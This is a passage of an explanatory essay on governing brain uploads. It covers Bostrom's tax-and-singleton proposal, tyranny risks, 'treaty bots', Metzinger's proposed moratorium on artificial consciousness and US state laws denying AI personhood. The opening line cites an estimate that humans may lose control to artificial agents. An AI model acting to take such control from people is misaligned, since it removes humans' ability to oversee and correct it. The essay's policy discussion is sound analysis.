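Saad gives about a 5% chance that humans will enforce a universal ban on large simulations with conscious minds. He thinks it about three times as likely that we will lose control to artificial agents who choose not to run such simulations. A universal ban on copying minds, which his estimate doesn't cover, might be even less likely than a ban on simulations, because a copied worker could start earning money immediately, while a historian's simulation might never earn any.

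### Bostrom's tax and the need for a singleton

Bostrom wanted to stop competition from replacing conscious minds with mindless outsourcers. He preferred taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidising minds that keep their faculties to a ban, which would be simple but would give up a lot of useful production. People would then outsource only where it was most valuable, and the subsidised minds could still afford to make copies. He didn't want to eliminate every mindless competitor, since robots that feel nothing could still make everyone else richer.

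The tax and subsidy together would have to cancel out the outsourcers' entire advantage. Suppose outsourcers copy themselves 1% faster per round, and the policy removes 90% of that advantage. With one round a day, the remaining 0.1% advantage could still make them the majority within 40 years. The government would also have to raise the tax whenever someone invented a better module.

Bostrom also considers how individuals could protect their own values. Before installing a new mental ability, an upload could appoint a copy of herself to watch the results and undo the change if it made her into someone she wouldn't have wanted to become. This would help people who feared changing by accident, but not a society whose members changed on purpose to make more money. It also relies on copying, so a strict ban would rule it out.

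A country that subsidized leisure and consciousness would fall behind rivals that spent everything on growth. Selection would then operate among countries instead of individuals. Countries that foresaw this might cut their subsidies before any rival overtook them. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton, with no outside competitors, could sustain such a policy.

A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a lasting alliance of the leading powers or a shared moral code with provisions for its own enforcement. Bostrom thinks it could leave most of life alone and allow experiments, because it could still step in if one went wrong. Better surveillance and lie detection might help create a singleton, as might a series of disasters that turned people against a divided world.

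A singleton would also solve the problem of countries that allow copying, because nobody would be outside its jurisdiction. It would still need inspections to find hidden copies, and a small hidden population could grow quickly if inspectors missed it.

### Is the remedy worse than the danger?

Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton might increase the risk of an oppressive regime becoming global and permanent. People have usually outlived tyrants, fled from them, or relied on soldiers to refuse orders. In a singleton of uploads, the ruler could have backups, people would have nowhere to flee, and the army could consist entirely of copies of one loyal officer. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that better technology for enforcing agreements could make despots harder to overthrow and less dependent on other people's support.

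But a divided world of fast minds might be dangerous for humans too. Bostrom and Shulman point out that wars and revolutions might keep happening at their usual intervals, measured in the uploads' time. If a society had one violent upheaval per century and ran at 1,000 times human speed, there would be ten a year. A human who lived to 80 would have to survive 800 of them. They conclude that human safety requires extremely stable institutions, though these need not belong to a single world power.

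If a permanent tyranny would be about as bad as a world of mindless outsourcers, a singleton (a permanent world power that could control uploads) is worth having only if it is less likely to become a tyranny than competition is to produce the outsourcers. Nobody has good estimates of either probability, and Bostrom leaves open which policies people should support now. Creating a singleton would be hard to justify while there are no uploads. Waiting for proof could also be a mistake, because a type of upload that copies itself slightly faster than others can still be rare a couple of years before it takes over.

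A treaty that covered only copying might be a reasonable compromise. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that rival powers could enforce an agreement by jointly building digital minds called "treaty bots". If one side was much better at programming, the weaker side could design the bot and the stronger side could inspect it, so that the stronger side couldn't hide a flaw in it. This would fail if the weaker side couldn't build a capable enough bot.

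Countries that signed a narrow treaty on copying minds could still disagree about everything else, so a tyrant would have less power to seize. But the treaty would probably need inspectors in every large computer, and a would-be tyrant would have a strong motive to control those inspectors.

### A moratorium until 2050

In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) proposes intervening much earlier in the process, with a global ban until 2050 on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He wants to prevent machines from suffering, rather than to protect biological humans.

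Metzinger argues that we have no good theory of consciousness, and no theory of suffering that applies to both computers and animals. We therefore cannot calculate the risk of creating vast and possibly irreversible suffering, and he considers it unethical to take such a risk. He adds that suffering might even be profitable if it motivated AI systems to learn faster. In his view, evolution has already produced one "explosion" of suffering in animals, and we should not risk a second in machines.

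He also wants more research into what suffering is, which could lead governments to lift the ban early, narrow it or extend it past 2050. He concedes that this research might lead to the first machine that suffers.

Anyone trying to emulate a whole human brain would probably break this ban. Schons doesn't expect the first human emulation before the late 2040s, so the moratorium would end at about the time human emulation might become possible. But it could prevent the mouse emulations he expects in the 2030s. It would also be easier to enforce than a limit on copying, at least at first, because few people work on brain emulation and they need specialised microscopes.

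The word "knowingly" leaves a large gap in the ban, because a company that believed computers could never feel anything could say it wasn't knowingly risking artificial consciousness. Even if the ban held until 2050, computers would get cheaper in the meantime, so Hanson's argument about delay would apply.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls Metzinger's argument unsound as it stands and based on a kind of category error common in discussions of AI. The paper describes the disputed prediction as an explosion of "human-like suffering". That prediction is easier to defend for uploads than for other machines, since if any computer can suffer as humans do, a faithful copy of a human brain would be the most likely to.

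### Laws that deny AI personhood

Recent surveys of US state legislation describe no law that limits the copying of minds, but several states have declared that AI cannot be a legal person. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Idaho passed the first such law in 2022. It also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. Utah followed in January 2024 and added plants and the weather, among other things.

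The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have passed or considered such laws. North Dakota passed one in 2023. Oklahoma's House approved a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it apparently did not become law. In June, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported that the state still had very little AI regulation, with a law about AI in schools among the few exceptions. The Regulatory Review lists Tennessee's bill as pending, but the law firm Orrick's tracker of AI laws includes it, dated 23 April 2026. James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reports that a Kentucky legislator proposed another such law in September, which would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

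Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* was aimed mostly at companies that might blame their software for accidents, but some of its wording would probably cover uploads. It defines AI as any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" that produces outputs by computational methods. If uploads counted as AI under the bill, they could not legally be persons, own property, marry or run companies, and everything they earned would belong to whoever was responsible for operating them. Ohio would also officially consider them unconscious. According to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page, the bill had reached a House committee but had not passed the House.

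Idaho's law might cover uploads even if a court decided that they weren't artificial intelligence, because a computer is an inanimate object. An upload could argue that she is the same natural person she was before the scan, and a judge would then have to address personal identity, a question philosophers haven't settled. The laws' sponsors might not sympathize with her, since their statements suggest that they want to reserve personhood for *Homo sapiens*.

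Denying uploads personhood would stop them from outvoting humans or taxing away human wealth, as long as the law lasted. But it would not limit their numbers, and could make copying more profitable. In Hanson's example, the lawyer stops making copies when the wage no longer supports a life she would accept. If she were property, her owner could ignore her wishes and keep copying her until the wage barely covered the cost of the hardware. Treating uploads as property could also provoke the kind of revolt Hanson warned about.

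In *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, Alexander and Simon (2025) call the Ohio bill overbroad, though they agree with its sponsor that a donkey that could speak would still not be human. In The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost objects that none of the nine states' laws and bills has an expiry date or requires a scientific review. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. He suggests making such laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or requiring a review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. If a state passed a ten-year law in 2026, legislators would have to renew it in 2036 and 2046 to keep it in force, probably before anyone had uploaded a human.
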